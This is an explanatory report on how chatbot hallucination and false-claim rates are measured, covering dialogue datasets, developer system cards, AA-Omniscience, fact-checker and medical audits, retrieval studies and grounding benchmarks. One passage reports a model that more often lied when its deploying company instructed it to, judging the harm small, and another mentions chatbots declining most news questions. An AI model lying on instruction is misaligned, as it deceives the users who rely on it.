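In a follow-up, *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) checked a much larger part of Wizard of Wikipedia and found hallucination in 71.4% of the wizards' replies. In one conversation, the apprentice asks whether the wizard surfs. The source only defines surfing, but the wizard answers, "I absolutely love to surf". The researchers paid crowdworkers to rewrite such replies so that the source supported them. The new version of this reply says that a bot cannot surf, then gives the definition. The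 crowdworkers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies. Of 500 resulting replies checked, 94.4% were faithful to their sources. Models trained on the edited conversations also became significantly more faithful, which is good evidence that hallucination comes partly from the training data.

### Did the models make it worse?

Dziri and colleagues next trained three models on each dataset and had the same two linguists judge 200 replies per model and dataset. The models were GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL. DoHA processes the source and the conversation separately. CTRL is GPT-2 with added control tokens, special inputs that steer it toward supported and less personal statements. The table gives the percentage of replies with any unsupported content.

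| Dataset | People | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0 | 81.2 | 68.5 | 36.0 |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5 | 81.5 | 72.5 | 67.0 |
| TopicalChat | 63.9 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 65.2 |

The paper concludes that models amplify the hallucination in their training data, except for CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia. The evidence is convincing for GPT-2, whose hallucination rate exceeds the human rate by 15 to 19 points on every dataset. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the share of replies with no supported content rises from 19.7% for humans to 66.0% for GPT-2. But each percentage is based on only 200 replies, so its margin of error is up to seven points. DoHA's increase is clear only on TopicalChat, and CTRL's two small increases could easily be due to chance.

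Although CTRL succeeded on Wizard of Wikipedia, the linguists marked 42% of its replies as supported but uncooperative, mostly because they copied large parts of the source and ignored what the other speaker had said. Only 19.5% of its replies were both faithful and cooperative, compared with 24.1% of human replies.

Rashkin and colleagues found the opposite. In their sample from Wizard of Wikipedia, the source fully supported only 15.6% of the human replies, compared with 19.8% for the original system of Dinan and colleagues, the lowest of the models tested, and 92.4% for the highest, a model with control tokens like CTRL's. The choice of sample may account for the low human score. Rashkin and colleagues used only replies that followed a question, to avoid chit-chat, but many questions in these conversations are personal. For example, one wizard who is asked about visiting Kentucky answers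 that their parents come from there, which an encyclopedia could not support. The models differed too, so amplification seems to be a property of some models, especially GPT-2, rather than of models in general.

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) has the largest count from this period, with labels for 12,288 replies from four systems, each trained on the same three datasets. Of these replies, 70.1% contained something the source did not support, 23.5% were fully supported, and 6.4% were too generic to convey information. One system, asked to talk about Pokémon, replied that the series appeared on television in 1952, that Ringo Starr created it and George Carlin directed it, and that it ran to 100 episodes. The source mentions Starr and Carlin as narrators of *Thomas the Tank Engine* and gives Pokémon more than 750 episodes. The paper does not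 divide the 70.1% into contradictions like these, additions and off-topic remarks, because a pilot found the boundaries too hard to draw.

On the same dataset, with the wizard's sentence as the source, the linguists found that GPT-2 hallucinated in 81% of replies, while Santhanam and colleagues found rates of 3% to 22%. The linguists found that its unsupported content consisted mainly of personal statements. Santhanam and colleagues had crowdworkers filter out most replies of this kind before any were checked against the source. They also accepted information from the conversation as support, and their crowdworkers may have been more lenient than the linguists. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things, and neither measures how often GPT-2 stated a falsehood.

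### LaMDA and any known source

LaMDA, a family of chatbots from Google, came closer to a test of truth. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, ran their models on 784 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia but did not hold the replies to the wizard's sentence. Three crowdworkers per reply decided whether it made factual claims and whether a known source could verify them. Groundedness is then

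(replies with claims about the world that authoritative sources support) / (all replies with claims about the world)

A true addition such as the remark about Djokovic's ranking would count as grounded here, because a reader could look it up. In their instructions for labelling training data, Thoppilan and colleagues also exempted invented personal history, such as having baked three cakes last week, because they thought the model could improvise a persona.

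The largest model, with 137 billion parameters, scored 57.9% after pretraining alone, and the two smaller ones scored 45% and 47.1%. Further training on human ratings of quality and safety raised the largest model's score to 67.9%. The full LaMDA system adds a step in which the model drafts a reply, queries a search tool and rewrites the draft using the results, which raised the score to 73.2%. This last gain of about five points is barely larger than the sampling error, but the share of all replies that contained supported information also rose, from 50.5% to 62.3%. The full system's score increased with model size, from 53% to 64.6% to 73.2%, a more regular trend than GPT-2 showed with retrieved sources.

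More than a quarter of LaMDA's claim-making replies still lacked adequate support. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% for GPT-2 with retrieved passages, because GPT-2 had to stay within one passage, while LaMDA could draw on anything a crowdworker could find. An unverified claim may also be true but obscure.

Thoppilan and colleagues also report a "citation accuracy" of 65%, which they define as the share of replies that give a web address when they should. It does not measure whether the page at that address supports the claim.

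Some of the unsupported statements were plainly false. Asked about the fashion designer Alexander McQueen, the pretrained model correctly said that he died in February 2010 but added that he was murdered. The full system recommended the film *The Queen* as a showcase for his designs.

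## How often do current chatbots make false claims?

The first studies of knowledge-grounded chatbots mostly compared replies with a source. Testers of recent chatbots more often check whether a claim is true, using the web or a list of correct answers as evidence. For models released since late 2025, error rates in these tests range from under 1% to more than 70%. Much of that spread comes from how testers count, and the same model can have a very low rate under one method and a fairly high rate under another.

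### What the percentages count

Sources give at least three error rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Aigazine, a news site, reports two from OpenAI's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. About 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), an essay that cites Mashable's coverage of OpenAI's documents, gives an average of 10.9% without web browsing. The first two rates probably come from a run with browsing on.

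The first two rates differ because one counts claims and the other counts replies. Suppose that each claim has a probability e of being false, and that errors are independent of one another. A reply with n claims then contains at least one false claim with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 2% of a chatbot's claims are false and each reply contains 30 claims, the chance that a reply contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. The developer could still describe this chatbot as 98% accurate. With ten claims per reply, only about 18% of replies would contain a false one. A chatbot that writes longer answers therefore looks worse when testers count replies that contain errors, even if each claim is just as reliable.

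Errors are probably not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, employer and date of death wrong together. Such clustering lowers the share of faulty replies, because the same number of false claims is concentrated in fewer replies. If replies contain 30 claims each and 2% of claims are false, the average is 0.6 false claims per reply. At that average, 60% of replies would be faulty if each faulty reply contained one false claim, but only 20% if each contained three.

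GPT-5.2's errors may be clustered in some replies. If errors were independent, rates of 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of replies would imply about seven claims per reply, and answers to factual questions often contain more. However, the reply figure counts only major errors, which could also explain why it is low.

Measured rates also depend on the choice of questions. OpenAI selects many of its test prompts because earlier models failed on them, and Fan and colleagues deliberately made HalluHard difficult, so neither test measures how often chatbots make false claims in ordinary use.

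A chatbot's error rate also depends on how testers count "I don't know". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, includes a test of factual questions in several languages. The model answered 12.1% of them wrongly, replied "Unsure" to 55.2%, and answered the other 32.7% correctly. Its error rate is thus 12% of all questions, 27% of the questions it tried to answer, or 18% of the questions it did not get right. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the 27%, but testers publish all three kinds of figure, often under the same name.

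### The developers' own figures

OpenAI's false-claim rates for GPT-5.2 are a reasonable guide to everyday use, because the company tested the model on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The published comparisons also include the two models before it, starting with GPT-5 from August 2025.

| Model | Wrong claims | Replies with a major error | Average rate without browsing |
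|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

If the last two columns measure the same thing with browsing on and off, browsing reduced the error rate by 57% for GPT-5, 31% for GPT-5.1 and 47% for GPT-5.2. It also changed the models' ranking, since GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 without the web and worse with it. Aigazine describes a drop of roughly 30 to 40%, which fits the comparison of GPT-5.2's replies with GPT-5.1's, but the drop is only 21% compared with GPT-5.

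A language model with web access graded these replies, and its mistakes can greatly distort measured error rates this low. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred correct claims, a true error rate of 0.8% would be measured as about 1.8%.

In August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for this update, covers three sets of prompts: a set representing ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts, conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access again graded the replies, and OpenAI counted both the wrong claims and the replies that contained at least one.

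GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. Luna made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% fewer on the others. OpenAI warns that none of the sets shows how common errors are in normal use. The reductions also don't give the error rates themselves, since a 60% drop could be from 10% to 4% or from 50% to 20%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month later, uses only conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI checked whether each new reply contained any factual error and whether it repeated the error the user had reported. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported one. The improvement was largest at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least.

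This kind of test can overstate a new model's improvement, because each conversation was included for an error that an earlier model made in it. A new model that made just as many mistakes in general, but in different places, would do better on these conversations than the model whose errors were used to select them. How much this affects the comparison with Sol depends on how many of the flagged errors were Sol's, and OpenAI attributes them only to "prior models".

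OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. These are probably not general error rates. The benchmark appears in the table of alignment results, among tests of whether the model goes beyond what it is allowed to do. The accompanying text describes an evaluation of misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, and says Astra makes inaccurate statements about them at a third of Sol's rate, which is about the ratio of the two scores. If the scores come from that evaluation, they measure false claims that a chatbot makes about itself, not how often it gets other facts wrong.

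The figure was also unstable. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's score went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points. That much noise is tolerable for a score of 80%, but it is about as large as a score of 4%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card does not give the number of test items, which is needed to calculate a margin of error.

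Anthropic compared Claude Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions answered from memory. The newer model declined fewer questions, so it gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic also found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complied when the company deploying it told it to lie, if it judged that the lie would do little harm. Such false claims come from the deployment as much as from the model, and plain factual questions would not reveal them.

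False premises in users' questions also still cause problems for chatbots. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview had an honesty rate of 80.0% on such questions, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made this test harder than in earlier system cards.

### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

The developers' figures come from different questions, so they cannot be used to compare the reliability of different companies' models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, gives these models the same questions in a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. It penalizes wrong answers because most benchmarks reward a model for guessing when it could abstain (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

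The current version of the benchmark, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies open answers, one attempt per question and no tools, so the benchmark tests what a model can recall without a source. This also matters for knowledge-grounded chatbots, because when the source lacks the answer, the model has only its memory to draw on.

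Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines three measures, which amount to the following:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the percentage of questions a model answered wrongly, out of those it did not answer correctly. A model that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and the last one wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The share of all questions that a model answered falsely equals its hallucination rate multiplied by one minus its accuracy, or its accuracy in percent minus its net score.

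Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads the current version of the benchmark with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of all questions falsely, which is 57% of the 21% that it did not get right. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on the previous version. Fable 5.1 therefore answered 24% of all questions falsely, a hallucination rate of about 73%. The benchmark's questions are hard, and this rate counts only those that the model did not get right, so it does not mean that three in four of the model's statements are false.

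Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4%. This rate excludes correct answers, so Argon answers at most about 4% of all questions falsely, and probably far fewer. But it also answers fewer questions. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the top net scores, at 67, 65 and 64, so Argon's net score is no higher than 64. Its accuracy is therefore at most about 65%, and it declined or only partly answered at least about a third of the questions.

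| Model | Version | Correct | False | Declined or partly correct | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 65% or less | 4% or less | about 33% or more | 4% |

(The 4%, the accuracies and the net scores are published figures. The rest follows from them, and rounding could shift the two higher hallucination rates by up to six points.)

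Which of these models is more reliable depends on how much damage a false answer does. In the net score, one false answer cancels one correct answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. This weighting may be suitable for a quiz but not for a pharmacy. As a hypothetical example, if Argon's accuracy were 50%, its false answers would make up 2% of the total, and it would overtake Fable 5.2 once a false answer counted about three times as much as a correct one.

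A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current version, at 8%. MiniCPM5-1B, also very small, had the lowest rate on the previous version, at 1%. Models of that size can store few facts, so they presumably got these rates by declining to answer almost every question.

The questions seem to be a fair test of recall. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of them, and a model trained on the published questions should score higher on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models, the average difference between the two sets was only 0.2 points. The Fable models' results partly reflect a second model, which sometimes answers when they do not. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 had supplied the answers to 9% of the questions put to Claude Fable 5.

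### Audits by fact-checkers and medical researchers

Benchmarks like AA-Omniscience use questions with short, settled answers. People also ask chatbots about a video they have just seen or a diet they have read about, and a few outside groups have tested chatbots on questions like these.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a trial of chatbots in February 2026. Shortly before publishing a fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put it to ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three of Google's Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), then asked it again after publication.

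In the first five months, Full Fact found 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Each entry in its list covers one claim, and several chatbots often got the same claim wrong, so the number of false answers is higher. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, which counts as one error. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so the share of answers that were false is unknown.

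OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Full Fact had reached the models through the interface for software developers, which OpenAI said was not the typical ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files. This second objection is serious because 32 of the 39 errors concern a picture or a video, and a chatbot that could not open the link may never have processed the image. Even so, a chatbot should not call a picture genuine without having processed it.

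Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. But by then, Full Fact's own articles on the claims were probably online, where the chatbot could find them. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra.

The second round of questions showed how much the chatbots depend on what is on the web. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself once the fact check appeared. However, two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission. Grok withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he was not the mayor.

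One Gemini error clearly shows that a claim can be supported by its source and still be false. When asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly replied that there were no such reports. But it added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles supporting this.

Full Fact found fewer problems when it asked about less contentious matters. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of a longer benchmark project, its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Annotators scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

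Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The errors were subtler. Some chatbots presented an old policy or figure as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all four nations. The second mistake is easy to miss because the rules are correct for that one part. The results differ from those of the earlier trial mostly because of how the questions were chosen. In the earlier trial, Full Fact asked only about claims it was already checking.

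The highest failure rate comes from a medical audit in the journal BMJ Open, which BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* summarised in April 2026. In February 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They judged 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic.

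The researchers called an answer "problematic" if it could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. They also scored completeness and looked for false balance, where a chatbot gives scientific and unscientific views equal weight. An answer can fail on any of these grounds without containing a false statement.

The researchers also wrote the questions to push the chatbots toward misinformation, and acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did much better on questions with a fixed set of possible answers. They performed best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

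Two findings do not depend on the definition of "problematic". The chatbots declined to answer only twice in 250 attempts, and none produced a fully accurate list of references. The audit is good evidence about chatbots in early 2025. But the tests took place six months before OpenAI released GPT-5, and developers have replaced their models several times since, so the results are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

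### Whether the rates are falling

The audits cannot show a trend, because the BMJ Open study tested its chatbots only once and Full Fact has only begun its series. The developers' figures do show improvement. OpenAI measured a fall between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, another between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a third between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Each comparison used different prompts, so multiplying the reductions would not give a reliable total since August 2025.

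AA-Omniscience allows a longer comparison, because Artificial Analysis used the first version of the benchmark from November 2025 until the autumn of 2026. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero at the start, meaning that the other 36 gave at least as many false answers as correct ones. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 43. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models in August, but this raised scores on the affected tests only slightly, so it cannot account for a rise of 30 points.

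Fable 5.2's score of 67 comes from the newer version, so it is not strictly comparable with Fable 5.1's. But most models score lower on that version because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The gain over Fable 5.1 is therefore probably real, as is the fall in false answers from about 24% of questions to 12%.

Much of the progress before that came from models answering more questions correctly rather than declining more often when they lacked the answer. Artificial Analysis attributed Fable 5's record score in June 2026 to its accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by 7 points, but The Decoder reported that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when it was uncertain.

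## Does giving a chatbot a source stop the false claims?

Giving a chatbot a source reduces its errors and makes it less dependent on recall, the ability that AA-Omniscience tests. In the experiments below, retrieval cut average error rates by 29% to 88%. But in many of the remaining errors, the chatbot cites a real page that does not support its claim, and a chatbot that follows its source closely will also repeat the source's mistakes.

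### The first measurement

In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) compared a language model that worked from memory with versions of the same model that could search Wikipedia. The model was BART-Large (400 million parameters), and they trained every version on Wizard of Wikipedia. The versions with retrieval used the conversation to find 5 or 25 relevant documents.

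The versions also differed in how they combined the documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the model reads each document z separately, alongside the conversation x. The version called RAG-Token then computes the probability of each token of the reply as a weighted average over the documents:

p(yₜ) = Σ p(z | x) × p(yₜ | x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The weight p(z | x) reflects the retriever's relevance score for the document. Because the model averages over the documents at every token, a reply can take a name from one document and a date from another. RAG-Sequence averages over whole replies instead, so each candidate reply is based on a single document. A third design, FiD-RAG, processes the documents separately, but the generator uses all of them at once as it writes.

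Researchers from the same laboratory judged 100 replies from each version, on topics that did not appear in the training conversations. They saw the conversation, the human wizard's reply and source, and the retrieved document whose wording was closest to the model's reply. A reply counted as hallucinated if any part of it was factually incorrect or mixed up ideas. This criterion comes closer to measuring truth than those used in most studies of the time, which covered only whether the source supported the reply. The judges also recorded whether the reply contained any correct knowledge, and they could answer "unclear" to either question.

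| Version | Documents | Some correct knowledge | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large from memory | 0 | 34.1% | 68.2% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 94.9% | 9.6% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 93.2% | 17.0% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 88.7% | 21.5% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 96.1% | 7.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 81.4% | 19.8% |

Three further versions with retrieval scored between 15.6% and 21.0%. The judges were assessing their own laboratory's work, and they could presumably tell which replies came from a system with retrieval because they saw the document. But mild bias could not plausibly explain the 47-point gap between 68.2% and the worst result with retrieval, which is also far larger than the sampling error of about 12 points.

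FiD-RAG's hallucination rate more than doubled when it received 25 documents instead of 5. The extra documents rank lower in the search, so they are more likely to be off-topic. Santhanam and colleagues also found more hallucination when retrieval was worse.

Giving a chatbot a source can correct some false claims but introduce others. Asked about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART-Large, answering without a source, said he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. FiD-RAG, which drew on Wikipedia, correctly gave his birth year as 1977 but called him the current manager of Monaco. That was true when Shuster and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia was made, but not when they published.

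A model with 400 million parameters can store few facts, so almost any relevant document would have improved its replies. Current models store far more, so a source can add less on easy questions. Testers have to ask harder questions to measure how much a source helps these models.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues wrote HalluHard for this purpose. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. One programming question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular networking protocol. A model that can name only three real ones may make up the other two.

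After the chatbot answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.

For law, research and medicine, an automatic judge then checks a sample of five claims from each reply:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation.
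2. The judge searches the web for the cited work, up to five times, until it has enough evidence.
3. It opens the most promising results, including PDF files, and selects the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in all.
4. It decides whether the cited work exists as described and whether that work backs the claim. If the answer to either question is no, the claim counts as hallucinated.

Programming replies rarely cite anything, so the judge checks for packages, functions and installation commands that do not exist. A reply fails if it contains even one.

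The judge usually agreed with human annotators. On claims from ten replies, it matched the consensus of two annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the source existed and 87.9% of the time on whether the source backed the claim. The two annotators agreed with each other 93.5% of the time on the first question and 92.5% on the second. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a human annotator accepted 94% of the judge's verdicts on existence and 86% of those on content.

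Many of the disagreements are about strictness. The judge rejected one citation because the article ended on page 645 and the chatbot had written 644. It also rejected a claim about letting students struggle with physics problems, because the cited book on learning supported the general idea but did not contain the chatbot's sample questions. In other cases it was too lenient. If it erred equally often in both directions, a measured rate of 30% would mean a true rate of about 24%, and a measured 84% would mean about 95%. The judge's mistakes would then make the benefit of search look smaller than it is.

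These examples also show that HalluHard counts an unsupported claim as a hallucination even if it is true. A true statement counts as one if the chatbot cites the wrong paper for it, and so does a statement that the cited paper supports only in part. This helps explain why GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong in OpenAI's test but had an average hallucination rate of 38.2% in HalluHard. Web search was on in HalluHard and probably in OpenAI's test too. HalluHard's harder questions also account for some of the gap.

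### What web search changed

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

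Search halved Opus 4.5's average and cut GPT-5.2's by 29%. The test without search was unusually hard, because the models had to produce exact citations from memory, which few users would ask them to do. The average also mixes two units, since three columns count claims and the programming column counts replies.

Each model had one subject in which search did not help. For Opus 4.5 it was programming, where the rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. With 600 replies in each condition, a rise of this size could easily be chance, but a large improvement would have been visible. Most of the rise came from Elixir, a less common language, where the rate went from 23.3% to 32.0%. GPT-5.2's rate on the same questions fell by half with search, so the web evidently contains the information needed to avoid these errors. Perhaps Opus 4.5 searched less often when writing code, or searched but then wrote the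 function calls from memory.

Law was the exception for GPT-5.2. Reasoning before answering had already reduced the rate in law from 46.4% to 33.5%, and search did not lower it further.

Both models date from late 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so the rates no longer reflect the best systems. They are still useful for seeing which errors search removes.

### Missing sources and sources without the claim

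Search affected the judge's two checks very differently. When Opus 4.5 answered research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a missing or misidentified source from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with content the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%.

The content figures include nearly all the claims with missing sources, since a work that does not exist cannot back anything. Subtracting the missing sources from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real work without support from it:

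| Model, research questions | Source missing or misidentified | Real source, claim not backed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the missing sources for both models. It also halved the share of claims that misuse a real source for Opus 4.5, but barely changed that share for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 cited many more real works with search on, so the chance that a real work did not support its claim fell from 66% to 49%.

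The kind of source probably explains part of the difference between the models. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedic pages more often. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links their searches returned. A chatbot then has only the title and perhaps the abstract, and has to fill in the details from memory. An encyclopedia page is easier to open and makes more general claims, so it is easier to cite correctly. GPT-5.2's higher rate may therefore reflect its use of sources that are harder to cite, as well as less careful use of them.

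Retrieval can give a chatbot the address of a document without its full contents. A search tool that returns only titles and short extracts will correct the chatbot's citations but leave many of its false claims unchanged.

### Later turns and obscure subjects

In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, since each new reply takes the whole conversation so far as input. As evidence, they measured the share of incorrect references in the first reply that came back later. On research questions, it ranged from about 4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

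This can be only part of the explanation. Opus 4.5 repeated just 10 of its 256 incorrect references, so nearly all of its later errors were new. The follow-up questions may have been harder. In the legal conversations, for instance, the model that wrote them had instructions to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles, and a specific question needs a more detailed source. The trend was the opposite in programming, where conversations began with a broad request and narrowed to fixing one function, which leaves less to make up.

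In a separate test, Fan and colleagues gave models 350 short questions about obscure real artworks and papers and invented ones, using the same wording for both. One question was about the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and another was about which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, which does not exist. The models did better on the invented items because they declined to answer those more often.

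This matters because many chatbots decide when to search. A chatbot that searches only when it has no answer would skip the search for many obscure items, where a source would help most. Reasoning may reduce the problem for some models. GPT-5.2 declined considerably more of the obscure questions when it reasoned first, but the DeepSeek models declined fewer.

### When the document is already supplied

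Some of the errors in HalluHard come from a failed search or an unopened file. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, removes those steps by giving the model the document. The first version had 1,719 examples, each with an instruction, a document and a user's request (Google DeepMind, 2024). Three language models from different companies judged first whether the reply properly addressed the request, and then whether the document supported the reply. A reply that failed the first check scored zero, so a model could not do well by writing one safe sentence.

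A second version with improved judges became part of a larger set of tests in December 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) keeps some of the examples private, so that developers cannot train on them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives these scores, with margins of error of about two points for the grounding column:

| Model | Replies grounded in the document | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
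| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |

Even the best model here failed on about a quarter of the examples when given the right document. This rate does not measure the share of unsupported claims, because the judges assessed long replies as a whole and failed some for not answering the request. One unsupported claim could presumably fail a reply.

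Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor at answering from memory but 5 points lower at staying with a document. Both differences are larger than the margins of error. One possible reason for the lower score is that a model with more knowledge has more to add, and even a true addition counts as a failure if the document does not contain it.

These scores are a year old and do not cover the current leading models, but they show that a model can gain factual knowledge without getting better at keeping to a source.

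### When the source is false

FACTS Grounding treats the provided document as accurate, and HalluHard does the same with the cited work. But a source on the open web may be false. In Full Fact's trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash cited fake news articles about King Charles.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests how chatbots handle false stories already spreading online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes the three kinds of prompt used in the tests. A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes it is true, and a malicious prompt is written to get around the model's safeguards.

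The 35% figure measures how well chatbots resist falsehoods chosen as a test, not how often they get the news wrong. Every prompt concerns a known falsehood, and two of the three kinds of prompt push the chatbot toward it.

Much of the rise may also come from chatbots answering more often. Axios reports that in 2024 developers had trained most of them to decline most questions about news and politics. By 2025 those refusals had ended. A chatbot that declines to answer repeats no false claims, so the rate would have gone up even if the answers were no worse.

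Perplexity is harder to explain in this way, because it debunked every false claim in August 2024. A year later it repeated false claims in 47% of its answers, although it is built to search the web and cite what it finds. The Decoder reports rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini in the same audit. Those rates would fit three and five answers out of 30 prompts per chatbot. With so few prompts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points. Chance could explain Gemini's rise from 7% to 17%, but not Perplexity's much larger one.

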